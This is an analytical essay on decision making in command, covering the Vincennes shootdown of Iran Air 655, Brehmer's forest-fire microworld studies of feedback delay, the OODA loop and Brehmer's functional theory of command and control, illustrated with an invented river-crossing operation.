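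Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. People who pick individual stocks do not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

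How sure experts feel is a poor guide to whether they are right, because confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy. The same person may also be expert at one task and not at another that looks similar. A review by James Shanteau listed photo interpreters and test pilots among professionals who perform well, and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions one can specify.

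Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker because both have reliable patterns and a great deal of uncertainty. They seem right about the patterns but too optimistic about a commander's chance to learn them. A poker player sees thousands of hands and soon knows who won each one, while a commander may fight only a handful of battles, whose results also depend on her subordinates, the weather and the enemy's mistakes. Exercises provide repetition, but they teach the enemy's habits only as well as their designers knew those habits.

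Some military judgements meet both conditions fairly well. An officer can learn how long an artillery battery takes to move, or whether tanks will bog down in a certain kind of field, because she soon finds out when she is wrong. Predicting an enemy commander's next move is harder because a capable enemy avoids patterns, which is why Thunholm counts originality among the marks of a good tactical decision. At the strategic level, Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range predictions. It may therefore be reasonable to trust a general's intuition about terrain but not her intuition about the enemy government.

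Even where intuition is unreliable, an algorithm may not do better. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, algorithms did better than people in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Their advantage in unpredictable settings comes largely from applying weak cues consistently. But building an algorithm requires many similar cases with a measurable outcome, and using it requires conditions that will not soon change. War seldom meets all of these requirements. Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise the algorithm, but warn that supervisors become less vigilant once it is in charge.

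### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded the radar data and the buttons the operators pressed, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the crew reported with what their consoles showed. The Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

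*Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship was in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew said in radio warnings that the waters were international. The table gives times in Greenwich Mean Time and distances in nautical miles.

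| Time | Distance | What the Aegis data showed | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, transmitting civilian code 6760 | Labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" under standing orders |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An operator read a military code and announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that an F-14 was closing; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
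| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain, who had permission to fire at this distance, held back |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Began reporting, late in this minute, that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 feet, climbing | The captain turned the firing key five seconds into the minute |

The missiles hit 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet. About seven minutes had passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds of that time, and he spent much of that period dealing with the boats.

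The radar tracked the airliner correctly, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. He would have had to read it from a smaller console display, which he habitually left to his operators. The Navy's superiors saw the problem, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* lists new displays among the changes they announced.

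The false F-14 report has a good technical explanation. The operator's code reader received signals from a fixed patch of sky or ground, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. He left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so he probably picked up the code of a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. He saw the code only briefly, and the ship's main system never linked it to the airliner.

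The altitude error is harder to explain. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that one operator, convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. This is another name for confirmation bias, and the direction of the error supports it. But Fogarty also thought the operator might have misread his display, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Three others supported the report of a descent, though they may not have reached that view independently. One person recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the medical team arrived only after the hearings had ended.

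Confirmation bias also fits Captain Rogers less well than the operator. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals that would mark it as a fighter. Several of the cues he later used were accurate but weak. For example, the airliner was three to four miles off the centre of its air corridor, and he had seen other airliners keep to the middle, but the corridor was 20 miles wide and the airliner was still inside it. His short experience had taught him an unreliable pattern, which is the risk Kahneman and Klein describe.

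The team's organisation removed a check that might have caught the error. Rogers had moved responsibility for air defence to a trusted officer beside him, who also had to talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the post that would normally have verified the operators' reports. The trusted officer passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout on his own console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 thesis, also considers organisation and context rather than stress alone.

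Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" because it was flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe was also defending the Navy, and he had initially told the public himself that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

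The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and partly because of past flights. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gun battle.

Formally comparing three courses of action would have helped Rogers little, because his choice was essentially to fire or wait. The mistakes were in describing the aircraft, the stage on which Aegis officers spend most of their effort. The adviser could have checked the altitude by glancing at his console.

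## Why people control changing situations badly

Captain Rogers had to make one irreversible decision, but most of a commander's work is a chain of decisions in which each order changes the situation for the next. Berndt Brehmer, a psychologist who later worked at the Swedish National Defence College, studied this kind of work from the 1980s onwards, mostly using simulated forest fires. His participants had particular trouble with delays.

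### One process controlling another

In an invited paper in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992), Brehmer defines dynamic decision making through the example of a fire chief. She has to make a series of decisions because no single order will put the fire out. The decisions depend on one another, since a crew she sends north is not available in the south. The fire changes both by itself and in response to her actions, so she can't easily tell how much of a change she caused. She also has to decide in real time, so a correct order may be useless if she gives it too late.

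The chief also cannot choose how often she has to decide. Brehmer notes that people in this position try to reduce the demands on themselves. An industrial plant operator, for example, may run the plant below its best output because the best output would require too many interventions.

Brehmer approached these tasks through control theory, the engineering study of how to bring a system to a desired state and keep it there. Control requires a goal, a way to observe the system, a way to act on it, and a model of how it behaves. The fire chief's goal is to put the fire out. She observes it through a spotter plane and acts on it through her crews. Her model is what she believes about how fast fire spreads and how fast crews work. If it is wrong, she may fail to put the fire out even with good reports and willing crews.

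Brehmer connected the difficulty of controlling a changing situation in war with the view of the elder Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian commander, that no plan survives contact with the enemy. A commander who follows a plan is using feedforward control, which means acting on a prediction. After contact, she has to rely on feedback control, which means responding to reports of how the enemy reacted to her last move, and those reports take time to arrive.

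The means of control also take time to work, so Brehmer describes the chief's problem as using one process to control another. For a uniform forest, he drew the burning area as a line that rises with time, more steeply in a strong wind. A second line shows the area the crews can deal with, which starts higher if there are more crews and rises faster if they are more efficient. When the fire's line is steeper, the crews can succeed only by arriving before the lines cross. This is why a quick, large response works well against fires.

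Different people may also need to watch the same process over different periods. In Brehmer's example of a hospital ward, the doctor reviews the treatment plan every 24 hours, the nurse adjusts it every six hours, and an aide watches the patient from minute to minute. Brehmer analysed levels of military command in the same way. Someone has to follow every skirmish, but a general who does so may miss a change that takes a week to develop.

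### Three kinds of delay

Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* (2005), distinguish three delays that can separate a decision from news of its result.

| Delay | What it means | Fire chief's example | Commander's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead time | The time before anything starts to respond to the decision | The crew has not set out yet | A battalion is still refuelling |
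| Time constant | The time the decision needs to take effect | The crew drives to the fire and fights it | The battalion marches to the river and crosses it |
| Information delay | The time between the effect and the report of it | The fire is out, but the crew has not called in | The battalion is across, but its radio is down |

The person in charge can't tell from a lack of news what is causing a delay. Suppose a commander orders engineers to blow up a bridge and hears nothing for twenty minutes. The engineers may not have started, they may still be laying charges, or they may have destroyed the bridge ten minutes ago and been unable to report it. Sending a second team could help if the first is stuck, but would waste a team if the bridge is already destroyed.

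These delays also require different adjustments. A commander has to compensate for dead time and time constants by giving orders before they are needed. She has to compensate for late reports by working out when her earlier orders have probably taken effect, so that she can use the units that received them again.

Even a short delay can cause a large error. Suppose a fire spreads in a circle whose radius grows by one unit a minute, and reports reach the chief four minutes late. When the reported radius is four, the true radius is eight. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the fire is four times as large as reported. A chief who relies on the report sends a quarter of the crews she needs if the number needed is proportional to the fire's area, or half if the crews only have to surround it.

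The same delay matters less once the fire is large. When the report gives a radius of 20, the true radius is 24, and she sends about 70 per cent of the crews the area requires. So the proportional error is greatest at the start, when the fire is easiest to stop. If the fire is shrinking, a late report leads her to send too many crews.

### Fires that needed one crew or four

Much of the evidence comes from microworlds, computer simulations that keep the main features of a real task and leave out most of its detail. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) prefer microworlds to studies of real disasters, because those studies are prone to hindsight bias, while in a microworld researchers can watch people decide before anyone knows the outcome.

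In NEWFIRE, a simulation by Leif Løvborg and Brehmer, the participant plays a fire chief with a map of forest divided into 324 squares. Eight fire-fighting units surround a base in the middle. Burning squares turn red, and the fire spreads with the wind. A unit takes one time step to move one square and another to set up, and then fights any fire in its square. Extra units in the same square do not put the fire out faster, so the participant has to predict which squares will be burning when the units arrive.

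Earlier experiments with fire simulations had suggested that people could cope with delays they could see. In the paper that Collyer printed, Brehmer reports that people compensated for the time units took to travel and extinguish fires, which was visible on the screen. They did not compensate for dead time or late reports, even when the experimenters told them about these delays. They also did not respond to delays by letting local crews make more of the decisions. Brehmer thought that long delays make this necessary, unless the person at the centre has a model that accounts for them. His summary gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how much performance suffered.

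In *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004), Brehmer and Nählinder examined whether people who seemed to handle visible delays well had learned the time constants or had simply learned to send many units quickly. In the first experiment, ten undergraduates each went through 28 scenarios. In eight, the fire was one or two squares from the nearest unit, and a single unit could put it out. In another eight, the fire was five or six squares away and would need four units by the time they arrived. The remaining twelve were fillers that made the pattern harder to guess. Seven of these had two fires, which gave participants a reason to hold some units back.

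Participants sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires and 3.2 to the close ones. They lost one square to each close fire, which was the best possible result, but used three times as many units as necessary. They lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, although correct orders from the starting positions would have limited the loss to four. Brehmer and Nählinder suspect that participants sent enough units to the distant fires but put them in the wrong squares.

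The participants also found a way to avoid learning the time constants. In the 40 seconds before each fire broke out, they moved almost all their units away from the base so that some would be fairly close to any fire. Cities similarly place fire stations so that a crew can reach any building within a set time. But once the units had moved, one and four were no longer exactly the right numbers of units, which made it hard to judge how precise the participants' responses were.

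In the second experiment, therefore, 40 undergraduates were not allowed to move any unit before a fire started. The wind and the units' starting positions changed between scenarios for one group and stayed the same for the other. Participants saw a running total of costs and were told to put out fires quickly and cheaply.

This time, participants sent about as many units to a close fire as to a distant one in the first time unit after it started. The average number sent rose from 1.6 in the first five scenarios to 2.5 in the last five. Because 2.5 is also the average of one and four, someone looking only at the overall average might have concluded that participants had learned the task. Those who lost the least forest sent more units at once than those who lost the most, but were no better at telling the two kinds of fire apart. Brehmer and Nählinder describe the rule participants had learned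 as responding "rapidly and massively".

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 40 |
| Units could move before the fire | Yes | No |
| Seconds per time unit | 20 | 10 |
| Share of scenarios with two fires | 25% | 35% |
| Scenarios in which the base burned | 0.7% | 11% |
| Average squares lost in the last block | 2 | 38 |

Brehmer and Nählinder conclude from this comparison that positioning units in advance helped a great deal. It probably did help, but the second experiment was also harder in other ways. Its clock ran twice as fast, though they doubt that this mattered. It also had a larger share of two-fire scenarios, 35 per cent against 25 per cent in the first experiment. They give the first experiment's share as 43 per cent because they counted all twelve fillers as two-fire scenarios, although five had only one fire.

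Scoring also explains part of the difference in squares lost. In the second experiment, losing the base counted as losing all 324 squares, while the analysis of the first experiment left such scenarios out. The 84 lost bases in the second experiment add about 34 squares to its average over all 800 scenarios. The finding that participants failed to distinguish close from distant fires is sounder, because it does not depend on comparing the two experiments.

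### Better safe than sorry

The following year, Brehmer and Elg tested whether people replace timing with a different shortcut, doing whatever has worked most often. They gave 46 students a simpler version of the task. Each fire needed either one unit or two, and the students gave only the first orders, after which the program told them whether those orders were the best possible. Of the 60 practice fires, 80 per cent needed two units for one group and one unit for the other. Both groups then faced 30 test fires, half of each kind, without feedback.

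| Most practice fires needed | Sent two units when one was enough | Sent one unit when two were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Two units | 49% | 8% |
| One unit | 16% | 27% |

Neither group based its decisions on frequency alone. Brehmer and Elg proposed that participants who were unsure followed a rule of "better safe than sorry". Sending an unnecessary second unit only adds to the cost, while failing to send a needed one lets the fire escape.

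This explains the first group's mistakes well, since nearly all of them were on the cautious side, but it explains the second group's less well. The second group sent too few units more often than too many, although sending too few was more dangerous, so practice with small fires seems to have made them less cautious. Both groups also learned something about timing. The second group sent two units to 73 per cent of the fires that needed them and to 16 per cent of those that did not. Any learning happened early, since neither group improved measurably over the 60 practice fires.

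Over-response may be a reasonable way to satisfice. The participants reached their main goal less efficiently than they could have, but without calculations they were unlikely to manage in their heads. Brehmer and Nählinder could not tell whether participants were unable to learn the time constants or were content to do without them.

How useful the rule is to a commander depends on how much of her force she can spare. If she sends her whole reserve against the first attack, she may have nothing left to meet a second one elsewhere. Unlike a fire, an enemy who expects this can stage a small attack to draw the reserve away. Sending too little is also dangerous, so she needs to judge which mistake she could recover from.

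### Whether practice helps

The researcher John Sterman was especially pessimistic about people's ability to control systems with delays, and concluded that they lack the mental equipment to understand such systems. He studied the beer game, in which players manage stock in a supply chain. Players tend to forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order more and end up with far too much when it all arrives.

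Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006), found that people improved considerably with enough practice. Each of their 20 participants played a beer distributor for 20 rounds of 52 simulated weeks, making 1,040 decisions. An order took one week to reach the factory, and the beer took two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer cost a dollar. Demand rose and fell in the same sequence every round, but the timing of the changes varied slightly.

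The average cost fell from 372 in the first round to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Half the participants thought aloud while they played. At first they mostly mentioned current demand and their own stock, and rarely planned ahead. By the last round, they commonly planned ahead and mentioned beer already on its way about three times as often.

In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the information that did not help with the order, such as other companies' stock. The average first-round cost fell to 218, about 40 per cent lower than before. By the eleventh round the advantage had disappeared (157 against 153). This suggests that showing people less information can speed up learning, but that they eventually work out what to ignore on their own.

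These results seem to conflict with the fire experiments, but differences between the tasks may explain why. The beer always took three weeks to arrive if the factory had stock, so participants could learn one delay over hundreds of decisions. In NEWFIRE, the right response depended on how far away each fire was and how it would spread. Real operations are more like the fires in this respect, and commanders can't repeat the same campaign twenty times.

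Participants may also learn more if someone explains why their decisions turned out as they did. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that seeing the results of one's decisions was not enough alone to improve performance in such tasks. Participants given cognitive feedback, which explains how the parts of a task affect one another, did best, followed by those given guidance in advance. An after-action review, in which a unit discusses an exercise, could provide this kind of explanation if it covers more than who won.

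General instruction has been less effective. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues asked people to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town, for ten simulated years. Short courses on handling complex systems made no difference to how well they did. In Moro, a simulation of a tribe in the Sahara, experienced managers did better than students, although they knew no more about developing countries. The managers collected more information, planned better and checked the results of their decisions more often. It is not clear how they acquired these habits.

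People who fail in these simulations often show the same patterns, which Dörner called pathologies of decision making. Some jump from one problem to another, while others retreat into a single problem they feel able to solve. Some refuse to decide, blame others, or delegate responsibilities they should keep. Dörner thought these patterns result from failure and lost confidence, and then make matters worse. Brehmer suggested watching for them as signs that a task has become too much for someone.

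Dörner and Güss have since extended the catalogue to 24 errors, based on watching people in the Moro simulation, a simulated chocolate company, and a fire simulation called WINFIRE. One error is methodical rigidity, which means repeating a familiar sequence of actions after conditions have changed. Dörner took the idea from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. The catalogue shows that these errors occur, but not how common they are or whether officers make them as often as students do.

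### From forest fires to war

The Swedish Armed Forces helped to fund the 2004 experiments, and researchers have adapted microworlds to questions closer to command. D3FIRE, a version of an earlier fire simulation, divides the task among four chiefs. Each sees only part of the fire, and they have to coordinate their crews, much as neighbouring units do in battle. At the strategic level, *Executive Force* (Gilljam and Bakken, 2003) presents a deliberately simple model of a large political and military conflict for exploring the consequences of national decisions. Such a model can give leaders practice with delays that would last months in reality, but the practice is only as good as the model's assumptions about how the other side will react.

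The fire experiments are weaker evidence about officers. The participants were paid students who had about 20 minutes to get used to the simulation. Officers have more experience and staffs to help them, but they also face opponents who hide their movements. The experiments are better evidence that people generally have difficulty with delay than of how large an officer's errors would be.

### What faster data processing can remove

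Software can shorten the information delay by merging, translating and passing on reports within seconds, but it can't report what no one has observed, such as damage inside a building or the position of a patrol that has stopped transmitting. It can also reduce the part of dead time that a staff spends writing and distributing orders, though not the part that soldiers spend loading and refuelling. It doesn't shorten the time constants, because a brigade still has to march to the river. Similarly, the effects of some adjustments in industrial plants only become apparent after hours (Brehmer, 1989, *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*), and a faster computer would not shorten that wait because the chemical reactions would take just as long.

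Suppose the crews also need four minutes to reach the circular fire. If reports are four minutes old, the chief hears that the radius is four when it is already eight, and her crews arrive when it is twelve. By then the fire covers nine times the reported area. With instant reports, she sends the crews four minutes earlier and they arrive when the radius is eight, so the fire they meet is less than half as large as it would be with delayed reports. But it is still four times the size it was when she gave the order, so if she matches her response to an accurate, current report, she sends only a quarter of what she needs.

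Software could also do the calculation for her. Brehmer thought simulations showing the likely consequences of different actions would be more useful than aids that lead people through a formal decision procedure. In the 2005 experiment, NEWFIRE was able to work out the best first orders for every fire because it contained the rules by which its fires spread. A program that predicts where an enemy brigade will be in four hours has no such rules, and the enemy commander may change the brigade's route after seeing the response.

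## Directing and coordinating: what command has to produce

Unlike Brehmer's fire chiefs, who sat alone at a screen and moved their crews themselves, a military commander works through other people who make their own decisions. A theory of command therefore has to describe what a whole headquarters does. Pigeau and McCann (2002), in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, report that after a year of intense study they found little agreement among officers or scientists even on what "command", "control" and "command and control" mean. Brehmer started with the OODA loop, the best-known model of military decision-making, and tried to repair it.

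### Boyd's loop and Brehmer's objections

The OODA loop is John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd, a fighter pilot and later a colonel in the US Air Force, drew the idea from air combat. In the short version that most officers learn, a pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre, flies it and starts again. If she completes the cycle faster than her opponent, he keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Military writers soon applied the loop to whole armies. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Boyd's thinking influenced the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine and is the basis for its idea of mission command.

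In *The Dynamic OODA Loop* (2005), Brehmer objected that the OODA loop, a model drawn from air combat, leaves out much of what makes command difficult. A fighter aircraft responds to its controls almost at once, and the pilot sees the result. A brigade may need hours to carry out an order, but the loop does not represent any delay. It also measures a commander by how quickly she acts rather than by what her actions achieve.

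In a hypothetical three-hour cycle, a brigade commander takes 30 minutes to decide, her battalion takes two hours to carry out the order, and the report of the result takes another 30 minutes. If she learns to decide in ten minutes, the whole cycle shrinks by only 11 per cent. If she also starts a new cycle every ten minutes, as a fighter pilot would, she can issue 15 orders before she hears what the first one did, and a battalion that tried to obey them all might do little but change direction.

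Brehmer's criticism fits the short version better than it fits Boyd's final diagram. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd labels a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test", and draws feedback arrows from both. He also shows orientation guiding action directly, without a separate decision, which resembles what Klein found in fire commanders. *Boyd's OODA 'Loop,' Really Final Edition* defends Boyd by arguing that the drawing was only a schematic of three processes and how they interact. But an arrow marked "feedback" does not show how long the feedback takes, so the objection about delay holds against both versions.

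Brehmer's replacement, the dynamic OODA loop, combines Boyd's cycle with the control theory Brehmer had used in the fire experiments. It begins with a mission and includes the military activity that follows an order and the delays before anyone knows its effect. *Sensor C2 in a Future Operational Environment* (Carlerby and Johansson, 2019) describes the name as a homage to Boyd.

### Purpose, function and form

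Two years later, in *Understanding the Functions of C2 Is the Key to Progress* (2007), Brehmer developed the loop into a functional theory that analyses command and control as a designer would analyse any made thing. Its purpose is why it exists, its functions are what it must do to serve that purpose, and its form is how it does them. Tehler, Brehmer and Jensen (2012), in *Designing societal safety*, trace these levels to a five-level scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which Brehmer cut to three. A designer works down from purpose to form, while someone trying to understand an existing headquarters can work up from its rooms, people and computers.

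In Brehmer's theory, C2 exists to direct and coordinate military effort. Direction means that the units all work towards the goal. Coordination means that their actions fit together in time and place, so that the units help one another or at least don't interfere with one another. Three functions produce direction and coordination: data collection gathers reports, sensemaking works out what they mean for the mission, and planning turns that understanding into orders. The 2007 paper listed military activity as a further function, since orders have no effect until someone carries them out.

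Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, *Modelling Command and Control in Networks* distinguishes explaining a single act at a given time from explaining a feature that every system of a certain kind has. Brehmer, like Simon in his work on design, used "function" in the second sense. Planning is therefore whatever turns an understanding of the situation into orders, in any command system. A general can do it in her head, a staff of fifty overnight, or a program in seconds. The theory doesn't specify who or what performs a function because that is a question of form.

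This is useful because people tend to start with the form. Tehler and colleagues read the 2010 risk analyses of all 21 Swedish county administrative boards, which are supposed to propose ways of making the counties safer. The boards described their proposals concretely but seldom connected them to a function or a purpose, and none stated what effect a proposal would have. Interviews with 14 people from the police, the rescue services and other authorities suggested that proposals to improve command had the same gap. A headquarters that asks for "an AI planning tool" has also named only a form. It still has to specify what function the tool should perform and how to judge whether it does so well.

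The theory's openness is also its main weakness. Carlerby and Johansson complain that Brehmer gives no guidelines for designing a structure that can carry out a given function. Structure covers who has the right to decide, who receives which information and who may talk to whom. In one brigade, a battalion that needs artillery may have to ask the brigade commander, while in another it may call the artillery directly. The two brigades will fight quite differently, but Brehmer's list of functions doesn't distinguish them because both collect data, make sense of it and plan.

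### One order, from mission to river bank

At 14:00 a brigade commander receives an order to hold a ridge east of a river by 06:00 the next morning, so that the rest of the division can pass below it. She has an infantry battalion with boats, a tank battalion that needs a bridge, artillery, one company of engineers with one pontoon bridge, and a single road to the water. The example is invented, and its timings serve only to show the dependencies.

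Data collection starts from the mission, which determines what the staff need to know. They need the depth of the river and the state of its banks, but not the rainfall in the next valley. Patrols find that only the old ferry landing has banks firm enough for tanks. A drone finds an enemy platoon on the far side. Division reports that the nearest large enemy force is ten hours' march from the ridge.

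Sensemaking is how the commander connects these facts to her mission and works out what to do. The platoon is too weak to hold the river, but it can raise the alarm, and ten hours later the enemy could be on the ridge in strength. The brigade is therefore in a race to the ridge that starts with the first shot. If the infantry cross at 22:00, the enemy can arrive at 08:00, so reaching the ridge at 06:00 would leave the brigade two hours to dig in.

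Planning then produces a timetable, which the staff send out as orders at 18:00.

| Time | What the orders require |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | The infantry start crossing by boat. The guns stop shelling the far bank before they land |
| 00:00 | The far bank is clear. The bridging trucks take the road and the engineers start building |
| 02:15 | The tanks leave a wood 45 minutes from the river |
| 03:00 | The bridge opens and the tanks start crossing |
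| 04:00 | The last tank is across |
| 06:00 | The tank battalion holds the ridge |

At 00:45 enemy shells wreck several pontoons, and the engineers now expect to finish at 04:00. Their report reaches the brigade at 01:15, and the staff must carry out all the functions again. They have an hour to work out what the damage means, change the plan and reach the tank battalion before it leaves the wood. If they fail, about 120 vehicles will wait for an hour on an open road.

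Even if they succeed, the tanks will reach the ridge at 07:00, an hour before the enemy. The commander may accept that, or send some of the infantry up the ridge on foot, which would leave fewer to protect the bridge. She should also tell the division, whose timetable depends on hers.

The same functions could have other forms.

| Function | What it produced for the crossing | Who or what might perform it |
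|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Depth, banks, enemy positions, later the damage report | Patrols, drones, engineers, sensors that report automatically |
| Sensemaking | The crossing is a ten-hour race, and only one landing will do | The commander, her staff, software that compares march times |
| Planning | The timetable and the orders | The staff, one experienced officer, planning software |
| Military activity | Boats across, a bridge, tanks on the ridge | Soldiers, and increasingly uncrewed vehicles |

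Unlike Boyd's loop, Brehmer's list has no separate step for deciding. In the example, people make decisions throughout. Someone chooses where to send the drone, someone judges the platoon too weak to matter, and the commander picks the plan. A machine that collects the data therefore makes some of the decisions, even if a person signs every order.

Carlerby and Johansson describe air defence units whose systems detect objects, classify them as targets and track them without human involvement. In some surface-to-air missile systems, the operator decides only whether to fire. People in a hierarchy still carry out most of the functions that follow data collection.

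Sensemaking is harder to hand over, partly because it is harder to observe. Jensen and Brehmer (2005), in *Sensemaking in the Fog of War*, tried to study it in 99 Swedish Army captains. The captains worked in 16 teams of five to seven, each with one member acting as brigade commander, and had six hours to write part of a brigade order while cameras recorded them. One experiment on planning teams varied how much information they received, and another varied how they communicated. Neither change affected the quality of the plans, as judged by military experts. Teams that were better at sensemaking did produce better plans, but abler officers may be better at both, so this does not prove that improving sensemaking would improve the plans. The first experiment is still evidence against assuming that more data alone will produce a better order.

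### What happens when one half is missing

The brigade could have clear direction and no coordination. The commander tells both battalions to get to the ridge by 06:00 and explains why, but doesn't say who crosses first. The tank battalion drives to the river at 22:00 to be early. With 50 metres between vehicles, its column fills six kilometres of the only road, and the bridging trucks are stuck behind it. If the road is not clear until 02:00, the bridge opens at 05:00 and the tanks reach the ridge at 08:00, at the same time as the enemy. Both battalion commanders understood the goal and acted sensibly on what they knew.

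With coordination but no direction, the crossing goes much better. The orders contain the whole timetable up to 04:00 but do not mention the ridge or the division behind. Every unit crosses on time, no column blocks another, and the guns never endanger the boats. Both battalions then dig in around the bridge, which seems to them to be the objective. At 08:00 the enemy occupies the ridge and starts shelling them.

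A headquarters would probably notice the traffic jam by midnight, but it might not notice the missing purpose until morning, because every report until then would be favorable. Planning software can be very good at removing clashes from a timetable, but the resulting timetable can still serve the wrong goal.

### Process more information, or need less

The staff in the example had an hour to react to one damaged bridge. A division has several brigades, and each can face similar problems with its own bridges and roads. The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), argued that a headquarters with less information than its task demands can either increase its capacity to process information or arrange its units and the task so that they need less of it.

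The argument follows the American organisation theorist Jay Galbraith, who defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information an organisation already has. When the gap is wider, people have to find out and pass on more information while the work is under way. Galbraith described two methods for each option, and all four have military equivalents.

| Option | Galbraith's method | In the river crossing | What it costs |
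|---|---|---|---|
| Process more | Better channels up and down the hierarchy | A larger staff, faster networks, planning software | More material for someone to read and check |
| Process more | Direct contact between units at the same level | A tank officer sits with the engineers and radios her battalion when the bridge is late | Each unit lends out a capable officer |
| Need less | Slack, meaning spare time or resources | A timetable with two free hours, or a spare set of pontoons | Idle equipment, or an earlier start |
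| Need less | Self-contained tasks | Each battalion gets its own bridge, guns and road | Twice the bridging equipment |

The damage at 00:45 would have required no new orders if the timetable had included two spare hours. The battalions could hardly have blocked one another if each had had its own bridge and road. Both remedies make ignorance less harmful without making anyone better informed. This way of working within human limits is easy to forget when a faster computer is available.

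A staff is the oldest way for a command to process more information. It lets several people read, calculate and write at once, and supplies the premises the commander reasons from. But staff officers also have to inform one another and keep requesting reports from the units. Carlerby and Johansson describe how dividing the work creates "knowledge bubbles". The people who steer a sensor often have no authority to decide where to point it, and yet others interpret the data it collects.

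Van Creveld's best-known example of the first option going wrong is the US Army in Vietnam. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above him in a helicopter, with the brigade and division commanders in their own helicopters higher up. All of them could see part of the fight and ask him about it by radio. They had more information than earlier generals, but answering their questions took the company commander's attention away from the enemy.

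Computers may change the balance between the options. Carlerby and Johansson attribute military hierarchies partly to the limits of communication technology. They also quote the systems theorist Nechansky, who argues that a system with enough data-processing capacity could do on two levels what one well-known model of organisations spreads over four. That may be true of the calculations, but whatever its processing speed, an intermediate headquarters also contains people who know the local ground and can take over if the enemy destroys the headquarters above them.

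### Mission command

Mission command means telling subordinates the purpose and leaving the method to them. It goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and many Western armies now teach it. *Tyranny of the Immediate*, a Canadian Forces College paper, describes it as mission-type orders and decentralised execution, aligned by a shared understanding of the commander's intent. Mission command belongs to van Creveld's second option, because a superior who does not choose the method needs far less information about local conditions. The U.S. Marine Corps manual similarly argues for accepting uncertainty and reducing how much certainty the force needs.

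A mission order to the tank battalion could be quite short. The battalion would have to hold the ridge by 06:00 so that the division can pass, and expect the enemy from 08:00. It would have to keep off the river road until 02:15 and stay out of the fields south of the mill, where the guns will be firing. The battalion commander would decide the route up the ridge, the formation and what to do about an enemy outpost.

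The instructions about the road and the fields have to restrict her. Knowing the purpose gives her direction, but she can't work out from it when the bridging trucks need the road. Mission command reduces the need for orders about direction more than the need for orders about coordination, and units that share one bridge will always need some coordinating orders. Direct contact between the battalion and the engineers would reduce that need, as would a second bridge.

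The advantage appears when something unexpected happens. The bridge is late, the radio has failed, and the battalion commander finds that a dry summer has made a ford to the north shallow enough for tanks. She knows the ridge matters and the bridge is only a means of reaching it, so she crosses at the ford. An officer who had only the timetable would have to wait for permission. But her initiative may cause trouble if, for example, another brigade plans to shell the ford and nobody can warn her.

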